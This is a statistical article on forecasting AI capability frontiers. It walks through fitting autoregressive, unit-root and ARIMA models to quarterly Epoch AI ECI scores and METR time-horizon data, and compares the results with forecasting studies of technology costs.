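Record-setting models arrive irregularly. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, 18 models set an overall ECI record between March 2023 (GPT-4) and June 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5), with gaps of 16 to 352 days between them. Taking the highest score to date at the end of each quarter makes the series regular, but the result depends on where the quarters end. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated March 31, 2025 in the data, the last day of the first quarter, so the frontier gains 1.96 points in that quarter and 2.88 in the next. If Google had released the model one day later, the gains would have been 0 and 4.84.

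Lucky measurements also bias a running maximum upward. If three models are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will overstate their capability by about 1.7 points on average. The ECI's uncertainty is large enough for this to matter. Fable 5 beat the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, by only 0.77 points, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

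The running maximum cannot fall, so it stays flat whenever no developer releases a better model. A flat stretch may mean research has stalled, or only that developers are still testing stronger models. An AR model treats both cases as quarters without progress.

Epoch AI fits its trend lines to record-setting releases at their actual dates, which removes the flat stretches. It also keeps separate records for reasoning and non-reasoning models, so GPT-4.5 counts as a non-reasoning record at 137.63, even though OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.67 two months earlier. Using individual releases works well for fitting a straight line against time but less well for an AR model, because the "previous value" might be two weeks or almost a year old.

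Another option is to connect the records with straight lines and read off a value for every day, which turns the 18 records into 1,184 values without adding any information. The daily change is constant between records, so an AR model will find strong persistence that the interpolation created. The method also uses information from the future. The interpolated frontier for September 30, 2024 is 137.8, but calculating it requires the score of o1, which OpenAI released in December. The actual record on that day was 136.64.

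### When the test changes

A benchmark revision can change the trend even if the AI models stay the same. When METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and switched testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates used slightly different sets of models.

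Mixing the versions can produce a false jump. Between o3 and GPT-5, the horizon rose from 94 to 138 minutes in version 1.0, a gain of 0.55 doublings, and from 121 to 214 minutes in version 1.1, a gain of 0.82. A forecaster who takes o3 from the old version and GPT-5 from the new one gets a rise from 94 to 214 minutes, or 1.19 doublings.

Models that took both versions make it possible to link them. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, did this for seven AI systems by fitting

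log(new horizon) = c + b log(old horizon)

If the slope b were 1, the revision would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the growth rate unchanged. The estimated slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a doubling in version 1.0 corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise in version 1.1, so multiplying the old horizons by a constant would not join the two series correctly.

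Costa also linked MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems. Here the slope depended on how the scores were transformed:

| Transformation of both scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit (like the logit, but based on the normal distribution) | 1.043 |
| None (raw percentages) | 1.312 |
| Logarithm | 1.984 |

On the logit scale, MMLU-Pro looks like the old test shifted by a constant amount, which corresponds to a slope of 1. In raw percentages, differences between models are about a third larger on MMLU-Pro. Six systems are too few to confirm a constant shift, since the confidence interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa calculates that a link based on so few systems has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is at least about 0.25. Detecting a departure of 0.1 would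 take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems. Even a slope of exactly 1 would not prove that the two tests measure the same thing, because MMLU-Pro has different questions, different answer options and more demanding reasoning.

A revised test can also run out of difficult tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) noted that none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours and that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the length of the longest tasks limits what it can measure in practice. A forecaster should treat a reading above 16 hours from version 1.1 as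 long but uncertain, and should not interpret the difference between 20 and 30 hours as progress. The longer tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues should help, but the forecaster will then have to link another version to the series.

Some errors affect the horizons much more than their growth rate. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor, for example, does not change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The change from version 1.0 to 1.1 affected the doubling time more because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones.

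### The quarterly ECI series

The worked example from here on is the quarter-end frontier of the ECI. All scores come from data Epoch AI accessed on September 1, 2026.

| Quarter | Record holder | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 |
| Q2 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 |
| Q3 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 |
| Q4 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 |
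| Q1 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 122.14 to 128.87 |
| Q2 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | fixed |
| Q3 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 132.97 to 138.02 |
| Q4 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 140.92 to 143.72 |
| Q1 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 142.62 to 147.29 |
| Q2 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 145.97 to 151.30 |
| Q3 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | fixed |
| Q4 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 153.04 to 157.24 |
| Q1 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 156.10 to 161.24 |
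| Q2 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch AI fixed their scores to define the scale. The series stops at the second quarter of 2026 because the third was still incomplete. The table omits the scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Fable 5.2 because they come from a later edition of the index. Epoch AI estimated the older values partly from benchmarks and results that appeared later, so a forecaster working in 2024 would have had a different table.

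Fourteen values are a very small sample. They give only 13 quarterly changes for estimating an AR(1) model's weight, constant and error variance. Three of those changes are zero and a fourth is only 0.32 points, so just nine quarters show substantial movement.

The flat start partly reflects when the data begin. Epoch AI did not include models released before January 2023, and it considers GPT-4 the first genuine frontier model in the dataset. The best earlier release in the data is Meta's LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, with a score of 109.71. A monthly series starting with LLaMA-65B would open with a misleading jump of more than 16 points. The quarterly series instead begins just after a major release, when a wait for the next record is unsurprising. The dataset lacks the earlier scores that would show how much progress led up to GPT-4, so a forecaster who treats the flat year as the normal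 pace before reasoning models will probably underestimate that pace.

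## Fitting raw scores that are not stationary

If a forecaster applies the Yule–Walker equations to the 14 raw quarterly ECI scores, the calculation runs without error but forecasts that the frontier of AI capability will fall. Least squares, applied to the same scores, forecasts that it will rise at an accelerating rate.

### Two forecasts from one record

The 14 scores have a mean of 139.92, and the latest score, 162.48, is 22.56 points above it. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2317.56, and the products of neighbouring deviations add up to 1886.62. The Yule–Walker weight for an AR(1) model is therefore 1886.62 / 2317.56 = 0.814, and the forecast for the third quarter of 2026 is

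139.92 + 0.814 × 22.56 = 158.3

This is 4.2 points below the current record. After four quarters the forecast is 149.8, slightly below GPT-5's score of August 2025. The fitted innovations have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so if they are normally distributed, the model gives a 71% chance that the frontier will be lower next quarter. The true chance is zero, because a running maximum cannot fall.

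Least squares pairs each of the last 13 scores with the score one quarter earlier. The earlier scores have a mean of 138.18 and the later ones a mean of 140.97. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1910.45, and the squared deviations of the earlier scores add up to 1769.25. The weight is 1910.45 / 1769.25 = 1.080, the constant is -8.24, and the forecast is

-8.24 + 1.0798 × 162.48 = 167.2

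A weight above 1 makes the model explosive. The predicted gains grow by 8% a quarter, from 4.7 points in the first quarter to 6.0 in the fourth.

| Quarter | Yule–Walker | Least squares | Least squares without 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 | 158.3 | 167.2 | 165.5 |
| Q4 2026 | 154.9 | 172.3 | 168.4 |
| Q1 2027 | 152.1 | 177.8 | 171.2 |
| Q2 2027 | 149.8 | 183.8 | 173.8 |

The explosive growth depends on the data from 2023, as the last column shows. The frontier stayed at 126.19 throughout that year and climbed only later, from higher levels. In an AR(1) model, predicted growth depends only on the current score, so the fit links high scores to fast growth. Without the four quarters of 2023, the weight drops from 1.08 to 0.95, and growth slows gradually towards a ceiling of about 224. That ceiling is as much an accident of the sample as the explosive growth. For comparison, the straight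 line that Epoch AI fits to record-setting reasoning models in the same data reaches 166.4 on October 1, 2026 and about 170 on January 1, 2027.

### Why the two methods disagree

The product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares. The sum of the products of neighbouring deviations in the Yule–Walker formula is therefore at most the sum of all the squared deviations minus half the first and half the last. A trending series starts and ends far from its mean, so the amount subtracted is large. Given the ECI's first and last deviations (-13.73 and 22.56) and its overall variance, the weight could not have exceeded 0.85, regardless of the scores in between. Because the weight is below 1, every forecast returns to the sample mean. That mean, 139.92, is only the average of a rising series, and the frontier passed it in late 2024.

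Least squares has no such limit because it never uses the last score as a predictor, so that score's square does not enter the denominator. That square is 22% of the total, and leaving it out raises the ratio from 0.81 to 1.04. Using separate means for the earlier and later scores raises it to 1.08. Least squares converges to the right weights in a long record, even with a unit root, but 14 quarters are too few for this to help much.

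The high Yule–Walker weight is only weak evidence that shocks to AI progress last a long time, because any trend produces high sample autocorrelation. Suppose that a series rises by 3.1 points a quarter, about the ECI's average slope, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Early readings are nearly all below the overall mean and late readings nearly all above it, so neighbouring deviations from the mean usually have the same sign and a positive product. Over 14 quarters, the sample autocorrelation at lag 1 will be about 0.77, compared with 0.79 if there were no errors. The ECI's 0.81 therefore mostly reflects the index's rise.

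### Two kinds of trending series

A series can trend upwards in two ways that have very different consequences for forecasts. A trend-stationary series varies around a fixed line:

x_t = α + βt + u_t

where β is the gain per period and u_t is a stationary deviation. After a shock, the series returns to the line. The simplest trending series with a unit root is the random walk with drift:

x_t = x_(t-1) + β + e_t

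It gains β per period on average, but every shock permanently changes the level from which it continues.

The invented index from the first section has a trend of 2 points a quarter and reaches 110 when the trend is at 104. If the index is trend-stationary with independent deviations, the 6 extra points will disappear, and the next forecast is 106. If it is a random walk with drift, the 6 points will stay, and the next forecast is 112. The first model treats the jump as an outlier, and the second treats it as a level shift. No calculation could distinguish the two in the third quarter, so choosing a model means deciding in advance how to interpret every jump. The table assumes that the trend is known and that the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 points.

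| Quarters ahead | Trend-stationary | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 ± 3.9 | 112 ± 3.9 |
| 4 | 112 ± 3.9 | 118 ± 7.8 |
| 8 | 120 ± 3.9 | 126 ± 11.1 |
| 16 | 136 ± 3.9 | 142 ± 15.7 |

The forecast interval for the trend-stationary series never widens, because the error depends only on the deviation in the target quarter. The random walk's error is the sum of all the shocks between the forecast date and that quarter, so its variance grows in proportion to the horizon.

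In practice the forecaster has to estimate the trend, which widens both intervals. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, show that for a record of n values and a horizon of h, the error variances become approximately

trend-stationary: σ² (1 + 4/n + 12h/n² + 12h²/n³)

random walk with drift: σ² h (1 + h/n)

Both now grow with the square of the horizon, because any error in the estimated slope builds up every quarter.

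They also worked out how much choosing the wrong model increases the forecast error. With 14 quarters of data, their formulas imply that treating a trend-stationary series as a random walk makes the mean squared error one quarter ahead about 1.6 times what it would be with the correct model. Fitting a fixed line to a random walk makes it about 2.9 times as large. A year ahead, the two mistakes increase the error by similar factors (about 1.7 and 1.6). A forecaster who can't tell which kind of series the ECI is should therefore lean towards the random walk for the next quarter, although the formulas assume independent errors and no structural break.

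Fitting a line to a random walk also makes the growth rate seem more certain than it is. In simulations with 100 periods, Clements and Hendry found that the usual formula understated the uncertainty by a factor of 12. The fitted line passes close to the data, as it would for any smooth wandering path, and the formula wrongly treats each nearby point as independent evidence for the slope.

### What the tests can decide with 14 quarters

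The standard way to look for a unit root is the Dickey–Fuller test, which regresses the change in the series on its previous level:

x_t - x_(t-1) = μ_0 + μ_1 t + ρ x_(t-1) + e_t

The coefficient ρ is one less than the weight on the last value. The null hypothesis is that ρ is zero and the series has a unit root. The test rejects this only if the data contradict it strongly enough. The alternative is that ρ is negative, so a series above its trend tends to fall back towards it. The augmented version adds earlier changes to the right-hand side to absorb any remaining autocorrelation.

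For the ECI, the estimate of ρ is -0.351 with a standard error of 0.144, which gives a test statistic of -2.44, the ratio of the two. The 5% threshold for such a short record is about -3.8, so the test does not reject the unit root. The threshold would be about -1.8 for a one-sided test in an ordinary regression with this many observations, but it is lower here because under a unit root the statistic tends to be well below zero even when ρ is zero. Adding one earlier change moves the statistic to -3.25 and the threshold to about -3.9, and the test still does not reject the unit root.

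This is hardly evidence for a unit root. The estimate implies a weight of 0.65 on the last value, which would mean that about a third of any shock disappears each quarter. With a standard error of 0.144, the test would have rejected a unit root only if the estimated weight had been below 0.45. The test therefore has low power, meaning that it often fails to reject a unit root when the series is stationary. *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root* points out that economists' frequent failure to reject unit roots might only mean that their data were uninformative.

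The KPSS test, named after these three economists and Yongcheol Shin, reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the series is stationary, either around a constant or around a trend. To test the second version, the forecaster fits a straight line and keeps a running total S_t of the deviations from it. If the series is trend-stationary, positive and negative deviations soon cancel and the total stays small. If it has a unit root, deviations of the same sign follow one another and the total drifts far from zero. The statistic is

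(S_1² + S_2² + ... + S_n²) / (n² v)

where v is an estimate of the deviations' long-run variance, which takes their autocorrelation into account. A large value counts against stationarity, and the usual 5% threshold for the trend version is 0.146.

The forecaster has to choose how many autocovariances to include in v, and for the ECI this choice determines the result:

| Autocovariances included | KPSS statistic | Trend-stationarity at the 5% level |
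|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | Rejected |
| 1 | 0.146 | On the threshold |
| 2 | 0.127 | Not rejected |

Including no lags in the KPSS test is hard to defend because the deviations are clearly autocorrelated. The test's critical value is also doubtful because it comes from theory about very long series. Kagalwala (2022) provides software, *kpsstest*, that calculates critical values for the sample at hand.

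With two autocovariances, neither test rejects its null hypothesis, so the ECI is compatible with both a unit root and a stationary series around a trend. Estima, which makes the statistics package RATS, warns users that this combination is quite possible. Fourteen quarters are too few to distinguish a shock that fades over a year from one that never fades. More frequent readings of the same period would not help much, because they would still cover only a few departures of the frontier from its trend.

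### Breaks that look like unit roots

Both tests assume that the trend, if there is one, is a single straight line. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that standard tests, including Dickey–Fuller, cannot reject a unit root, even with unlimited data, if the series is stationary around a trend whose level or slope changes once.

The ECI illustrates why. Its frontier bends upwards in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A single straight line through all 14 quarters is 6.4 points too low in the first quarter of 2023, 5.7 points too high a year later, and 2.4 points too low at the end. These deviations come in long runs because the line has the wrong shape. In the test, they resemble the persistent shocks of a random walk.

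Perron included the break in the regression. He considered a change in level, a change in slope, and both together, and his tests allowed for the break under both the null hypothesis and the alternative. He then retested 14 long American economic series, after Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser had found unit roots in almost all of them. Once he allowed for a sudden drop in level in 1929, he could reject the unit root for 11 of the series. In his interpretation, ordinary shocks to the economy faded, and only the Great Crash and the 1973 oil price shock had lasting effects.

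For AI, the equivalent would be that ordinary releases move the frontier above or below its trend only temporarily, while a rare event such as the arrival of reasoning models changes the trend itself. A forecaster who believed this would ignore most surprises and watch for the next change in the trend.

Perron chose the break dates in advance, which is the weakness of his method. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected to treating these dates as known. Economists pick 1929 because they have already seen the data for that year, and anyone who searches a random walk for its largest shift will always find one. Zivot and Andrews therefore ran the test for every possible break date, kept the result least favourable to a unit root, and compared it with a stricter threshold that allows for the search.

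The stricter threshold changed most of the verdicts. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, a survey by Byrne and Perman (2006), reports that Zivot and Andrews rejected a unit root for only 3 of 13 series when they used thresholds simulated for the actual sample sizes, and for 6 when they used thresholds for very long samples. Robin Lumsdaine and David Papell later allowed for two breaks and rejected it for 5. These series cover many decades and did not settle the dispute, so three and a half years of AI scores are unlikely to settle it.

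The same objection applies to the ECI. Although OpenAI's release of its first reasoning models in September 2024 is documented independently of the index, forecasters single it out from the many notable events in AI since 2023 partly because scores rose faster afterwards.

The null hypothesis of Zivot and Andrews is a unit root without any break, so their test may wrongly reject a unit root when the series has both a unit root and a break. Junsoo Lee and Mark Strazicich later addressed this with a test that allows two breaks under both hypotheses. Pentti Saikkonen and Helmut Lütkepohl modelled shifts that spread over several periods, which may suit AI better than a sudden kink, since developers adopted reasoning methods at different times. Byrne and Perman also relay a warning from the econometrician Bruce Hansen that the distinction between a unit root and a trend with breaks blurs once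 a series has several breaks. A random walk can be seen as a trend whose level breaks every quarter, so with enough breaks the two descriptions become the same.

### Imitating a trend with more weights

A defender of fitting raw scores could reply that an AR(1) model is too simple, and that a model with more weights could follow the trend without anyone removing it. In one sense this is true. Every straight line satisfies

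x_t = 2x_(t-1) - x_(t-2)

exactly, whatever its slope. If the last two values are 106 and 108, the next is 2 × 108 - 106 = 110. An AR(2) model with weights of 2 and -1 and no constant would therefore extend any line forever.

But Yule–Walker can never choose these weights. *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) gives the general condition for stationarity: all roots of the polynomial z^p - a_1 z^(p-1) - ... - a_p must lie strictly inside the unit circle. Here the polynomial is z² - 2z + 1 = (z - 1)², which has two roots at exactly 1. For two weights, the condition is equivalent to three inequalities, which *Computer Algebra Derivation of the Bias of Burg Estimators* lists:

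- a_2 lies between -1 and 1
- a_1 + a_2 < 1
- a_2 - a_1 < 1

They enclose a triangle, and the weights 2 and -1 are at one of its corners. Yule–Walker estimates always fall strictly inside the triangle.

The two Yule–Walker weights are far from 2 and -1, the values that would continue a straight line. For a perfect straight line of 14 points, they are 0.87 and -0.11. As the line gets longer, they approach 1 and 0, so the forecast approaches the last observed value and still misses the trend. For the ECI, the weights are 0.94 and -0.16, and the forecast for the next quarter is 158.2, almost the same as with one weight.

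An AR model can keep following a steady upward line only if its weights sum to exactly 1, with or without a constant. The weights of a stable model always sum to less than 1, however many there are, so its forecasts eventually settle at a fixed level.

Least squares can reach the boundary, but imitating a trend this way adds forecast error when the data are noisy. Suppose a series has a straight trend and independent errors with variance σ². The forecast 2x_(t-1) - x_(t-2) doubles the latest error and subtracts the one before it, so the variance of the forecast error is σ² (1 + 4 + 1) = 6σ². If the forecaster knew the trend, it would be only σ². Using more weights reduces the variance by averaging over more of the past, and the best eight weights that reproduce any line bring it down to about 1.6σ². However, with eight past values in every row, the ECI record provides only six rows for estimating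 eight weights and a constant.

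## Removing the trend before fitting

The standard fix is to remove the trend and fit the AR model to what remains. A forecaster can difference the series, replacing each score with its change from the previous quarter, or subtract a fitted line and keep the deviations. The forecaster then adds the predicted changes to the latest score, or the predicted deviations to the extended line.

### Differencing and ARIMA models

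The 14 quarterly ECI scores give 13 changes:

0, 0, 0, 0.32, 3.49, 6.64, 6.03, 1.96, 2.88, 2.49, 5.07, 3.48, 3.93

Statisticians call an AR model of such changes an ARIMA model, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. Three numbers describe it, in this order: how many AR weights it has, how many times the forecaster differences the series, and how many past errors enter the equation with their own weights. "Integrated" refers to adding the changes back up at the end. The random walk with drift is ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, and an AR(1) model of the changes is ARIMA(1,1,0).

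If the weight on the previous change is a, the AR(1) model of the changes can be rewritten in terms of the scores:

x_t = c + (1 + a) x_(t-1) - a x_(t-2) + e_t

The two weights on past scores sum to exactly 1 for any value of a, which is the condition for following a steady upward line. Yule–Walker estimates from the raw scores could not meet this condition, but differencing guarantees it before fitting.

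### The random walk with drift

The simplest forecast adds the average change every quarter, without modeling any dependence between changes. For the ECI, this average, called the drift, is 36.29/13 = 2.79 points, with a standard error of 0.64. The forecast rises from 162.48 to 165.3 in the third quarter of 2026 and 173.6 in the second quarter of 2027.

The scores in between cancel out of the average, so the drift depends only on the first score, which is GPT-4's, and the last. Using the lower end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's score would make the drift 3.21, and using the upper end would make it 2.49. The resulting forecasts for a year ahead differ by 2.9 points.

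To find the forecast interval, write β for the true drift and b for the estimate. After h quarters the forecast error is

h(β - b) + e_(t+1) + ... + e_(t+h)

The future shocks are independent with variance σ², so together they contribute hσ². The estimate b is an average of n changes and has a variance of σ²/n. Multiplying its error by h multiplies the variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add up to Clements and Hendry's formula for the random walk:

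σ² (h + h²/n)

where n is now the number of changes, 13. The forecaster replaces σ² with the sample variance s², which is 5.25 for the ECI changes (s = 2.29). Four quarters ahead, the error variance is 5.25 × (4 + 16/13) = 27.5, so the standard deviation is 5.24. Because s is itself an estimate, the 90% multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom and is 1.78 instead of the normal 1.64. The interval is therefore ±9.3 points. About a quarter of its variance comes from not knowing the drift, and at a horizon of 13 quarters that share would be half.

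For the next quarter, the interval is ±4.2, or 161.0 to 169.5. Its lower end is below the current record, and the model gives the frontier about a 13% chance of falling. That is far better than the 71% from Yule–Walker on the raw scores, but the frontier can't fall, so symmetric errors still don't suit it.

### Whether one change predicts the next

An AR(1) model of the changes is meant to improve on the plain average. The squared deviations of the changes from their average of 2.79 add up to 63.02, and the products of neighbouring deviations add up to 34.78, so the Yule–Walker weight is 34.78 / 63.02 = 0.55. The last change, 3.93, was 1.14 above average, so the forecast for the next change is 2.79 + 0.55 × 1.14 = 3.42. The forecasts for the three after that are 3.14, 2.98 and 2.90. These put the frontier at 165.9 next quarter and 174.9 in a year. The drift of 2.79 points per quarter accounts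 for 11.2 of the 12.4 points forecast to be gained over the year.

Least squares gives a weight of 0.57 on the same changes. On the raw scores, the two methods had given very different weights, 0.81 and 1.08. The methods still imply different long-run averages, and least squares forecasts 176.9 for the second quarter of 2027.

The weight affects the interval more than the central forecast. If it is 0.55, a good quarter tends to be followed by another, so forecast errors accumulate. Ignoring estimation error, the standard deviation four quarters ahead is 6.3 points with the weight and 4.6 without it.

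However, the weight of 0.55 is only two standard errors from zero (standard error about 0.28), and it is mostly an artefact of a rise in the average change. The first four changes average 0.08 points and the last nine average 4.00 (standard error 0.53). All four early changes are below the overall average of 2.79 and seven of the nine later ones are above it, so neighbouring changes tend to fall on the same side of it. A series of exactly four changes of 0.08 followed by nine of 4.00 would have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.72. Within the last nine changes, which begin in the second quarter of 2024, the autocorrelation is 0.08 (standard error 0.33).

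The trend in the raw scores similarly made them look more persistent than they were. Differencing removed that trend, but a shift in the average change then had the same effect. Nine changes are too few to show that the true autocorrelation is zero, since two standard errors either way cover about -0.6 to 0.7, but they leave little reason to trust the figure of 0.55.

### What differencing assumes

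Differencing produces a stationary series only if the average change, the variance of the changes and the dependence between changes all stay constant. The ECI appears to violate the first two conditions. The average change rose from 0.08 in the early group to 4.00 in the late group, and the standard deviation rose from 0.16 to 1.60. The gap between the two averages accounts for two thirds of the sum of squared deviations used to compute s². The overall drift of 2.79 and standard deviation of 2.29 therefore describe neither group.

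A change of slope always causes this problem. In the invented index that goes 100, 102, 107, 112, 117, the quarterly changes are 2, 5, 5 and 5, so differencing has turned a change in slope into a change in level. A random walk with drift forecasts that the index will rise by the average change, 4.25 points, each quarter. If the index keeps rising by 5 points a quarter, the forecast for a year ahead is 3 points too low.

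The forecaster can drop the changes from before the bend. With only the nine later changes, the ECI forecast for the second quarter of 2027 is 178.5 ± 7.1, compared with 173.6 ± 9.3 from all 13. This moves the forecast by 4.8 points, almost four times as much as adding the AR weight does. But the forecaster chooses the starting point after seeing the later scores, and the narrower interval holds only if the new pace lasts.

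Another option is to difference twice, which allows the pace to change randomly over time. The simplest such model predicts that the latest change will repeat every quarter, which gives an ECI of 178.2 in the second quarter of 2027. A shock to the pace affects the change in every later quarter, so the error variance after h quarters is σ²(1 + 4 + ... + h²). The 90% interval a year ahead is about ±18 points, twice as wide as that of the random walk with drift.

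### Subtracting a line instead

A straight line fitted to all 14 scores rises by 3.10 points a quarter. The Yule–Walker weight for deviations from this line is 0.59, and the latest score is 2.43 points above it. The forecast for the next quarter is the line's value of 163.1 plus 0.59 × 2.43, or 164.6. The forecast for a year ahead is only 0.3 points above the line.

| Method | Q3 2026 | Q2 2027 |
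|---|---|---|
| Straight line plus AR(1) on the deviations | 164.6 | 172.7 |
| Random walk with drift, all 13 changes | 165.3 | 173.6 |
| AR(1) on all 13 changes | 165.9 | 174.9 |
| Changes differenced again | 166.4 | 178.2 |
| Random walk with drift, last nine changes | 166.5 | 178.5 |

Subtracting a line is the wrong method if shocks last, as they do in a random walk. It also gives poor forecasts after the slope changes. Suppose the invented index stands at 117 and a forecaster still assumes the old pace of 2 points a quarter. The old line predicts 110 for the next quarter, and a random walk with the old drift predicts 119. If the new pace continues, the index will reach 122, so the line misses by 12 points and the random walk by 3. Differencing limits the error because each forecast starts from the latest score.

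Differencing is the wrong repair if deviations from the trend fade quickly. In a trend-stationary series with independent deviations u_t of variance σ², the change is

β + u_t - u_(t-1)

If benchmark scores follow a linear trend plus independent noise with variance σ², differencing removes the trend but leaves changes with variance 2σ². A high reading raises one change and lowers the next, so the lag-one autocorrelation of the changes is -0.5. A random walk with drift carries the noise in the latest score into every forecast, which doubles the error variance compared with forecasting from the true trend line, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

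An autocorrelation near -0.5 therefore suggests that the series should not be differenced. Recent ECI changes have an autocorrelation of 0.08, which is 1.7 standard errors higher and so mild evidence that differencing does no great harm. The evidence does less to rule out deviations from the trend that fade slowly. If 60% of each deviation carries over to the next quarter, the changes have an autocorrelation of -0.2, and nine changes are too few to distinguish that from 0.08.

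Measurement error is a related worry. The published 90% intervals for the last two scores in the series imply standard deviations of about 1.6 and 2.0 points. If those errors were independent, they alone would give the change between the scores a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but changes since the second quarter of 2024 have a standard deviation of only 1.6. Neighbouring models therefore probably share most of their error, which differencing removes. For example, an error in the scale's spacing would shift their scores together.

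The two repairs can also agree closely. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166.2 to 176.3 for the next frontier model. The random walk based on the last nine changes gives 170.5 for the same date, with an interval of 165.8 to 175.1. The forecasts agree because Claude Fable 5, the latest record holder in the data, was only 0.5 points above the line when Anthropic released it, and they would have differed immediately if it had been 6 points above.

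Subtracting a trend works best when there is a reason for deviations to fade. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, apply the method to the cost of installing solar panels in different countries. They extrapolate the global average as a trend and fit an AR(1) model, with a weight of about 0.85 a year, to each country's deviation from it. They suggest that countries learn from one another, which would explain why the deviations shrink. They also observe the global average each year, so a bend in it doesn't create the false deviations that a badly fitting straight line would.

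### How the random walk has performed for other technologies

Fourteen quarters are too few to show how well a random walk with drift forecasts technological progress, but longer records of other technologies can help. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested it on costs, which for many products fall by a roughly constant percentage a year, so that their logarithms follow a roughly straight line. They began with 66 annual series and kept the 53 in which costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most were for chemicals, but others were for transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and beer.

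They selected these series using the full records, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. The selection excluded nuclear power and crude oil. The results therefore apply to technologies that keep improving, and don't show whether a forecaster could have identified those technologies in advance.

In the backtest, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and the standard deviation from just five yearly changes, forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated standard deviation so that they could pool volatile technologies with steady ones. With m changes in the estimation window, the random walk with independent shocks predicts that the average squared error, measured this way, will be

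((m - 1)/(m - 3)) × (h + h²/m)

The first factor accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from so few changes. With m = 5, the formula gives an expected squared error of 2.4 one year ahead and 60 ten years ahead, so a typical error should grow fivefold over that range. The actual errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted.

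Farmer and Lafond accounted for the excess by letting part of each shock spill over into the next year:

x_t - x_(t-1) = β + v_t + θ v_(t-1)

where v_t is the year's new shock. This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, and a positive θ makes neighbouring changes similar. A single value of 0.63 for all technologies, equivalent to a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.45, matched the errors at nearly all horizons and also their distribution. But they chose 0.63 to fit the errors, and averaging the values estimated from individual series gave only about 0.25, which the distribution of errors rejected. The larger value may partly stand in for changes of slope. The ECI shows how a shift in the average change can look like autocorrelation.

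Adjusting the central forecasts for the spillover reduced errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead. As with the ECI, autocorrelation mainly affected the width of the forecast intervals. Applying θ = 0.63 to the 13 ECI changes would widen the year-ahead interval from ±9.3 to about ±12 points, but this θ was estimated from yearly costs and may not suit quarterly scores.

Longer estimation windows also improved the forecasts, up to 16 changes, the longest window in the main comparison. This suggests using as much data as possible, whereas the ECI example favours dropping the earliest changes. Both can be right, because the first result is an average over 53 technologies. Some of those cost series also had structural breaks, which Farmer and Lafond concluded were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts on average. That average is weak evidence about a series that has probably just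 had a break.

### Later tests and an earlier rival

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had already tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), fitting trends to the levels of the series. Farmer and Lafond report that those short-term forecasts were less accurate on average than the random walk's, which is direct evidence for differencing.

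Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best in the earlier study. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) differenced both costs and production and compared Wright's law with the plain random walk on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they supplied the actual future production figures. Production had mostly grown exponentially, so it added little information beyond the passage of time. Nearly all the technologies came from the 2015 study, so this was not independent confirmation. The spillover value that best fitted the errors also varied with the window and horizon, which the researchers took as a sign of some nonstationarity or a misspecified model.

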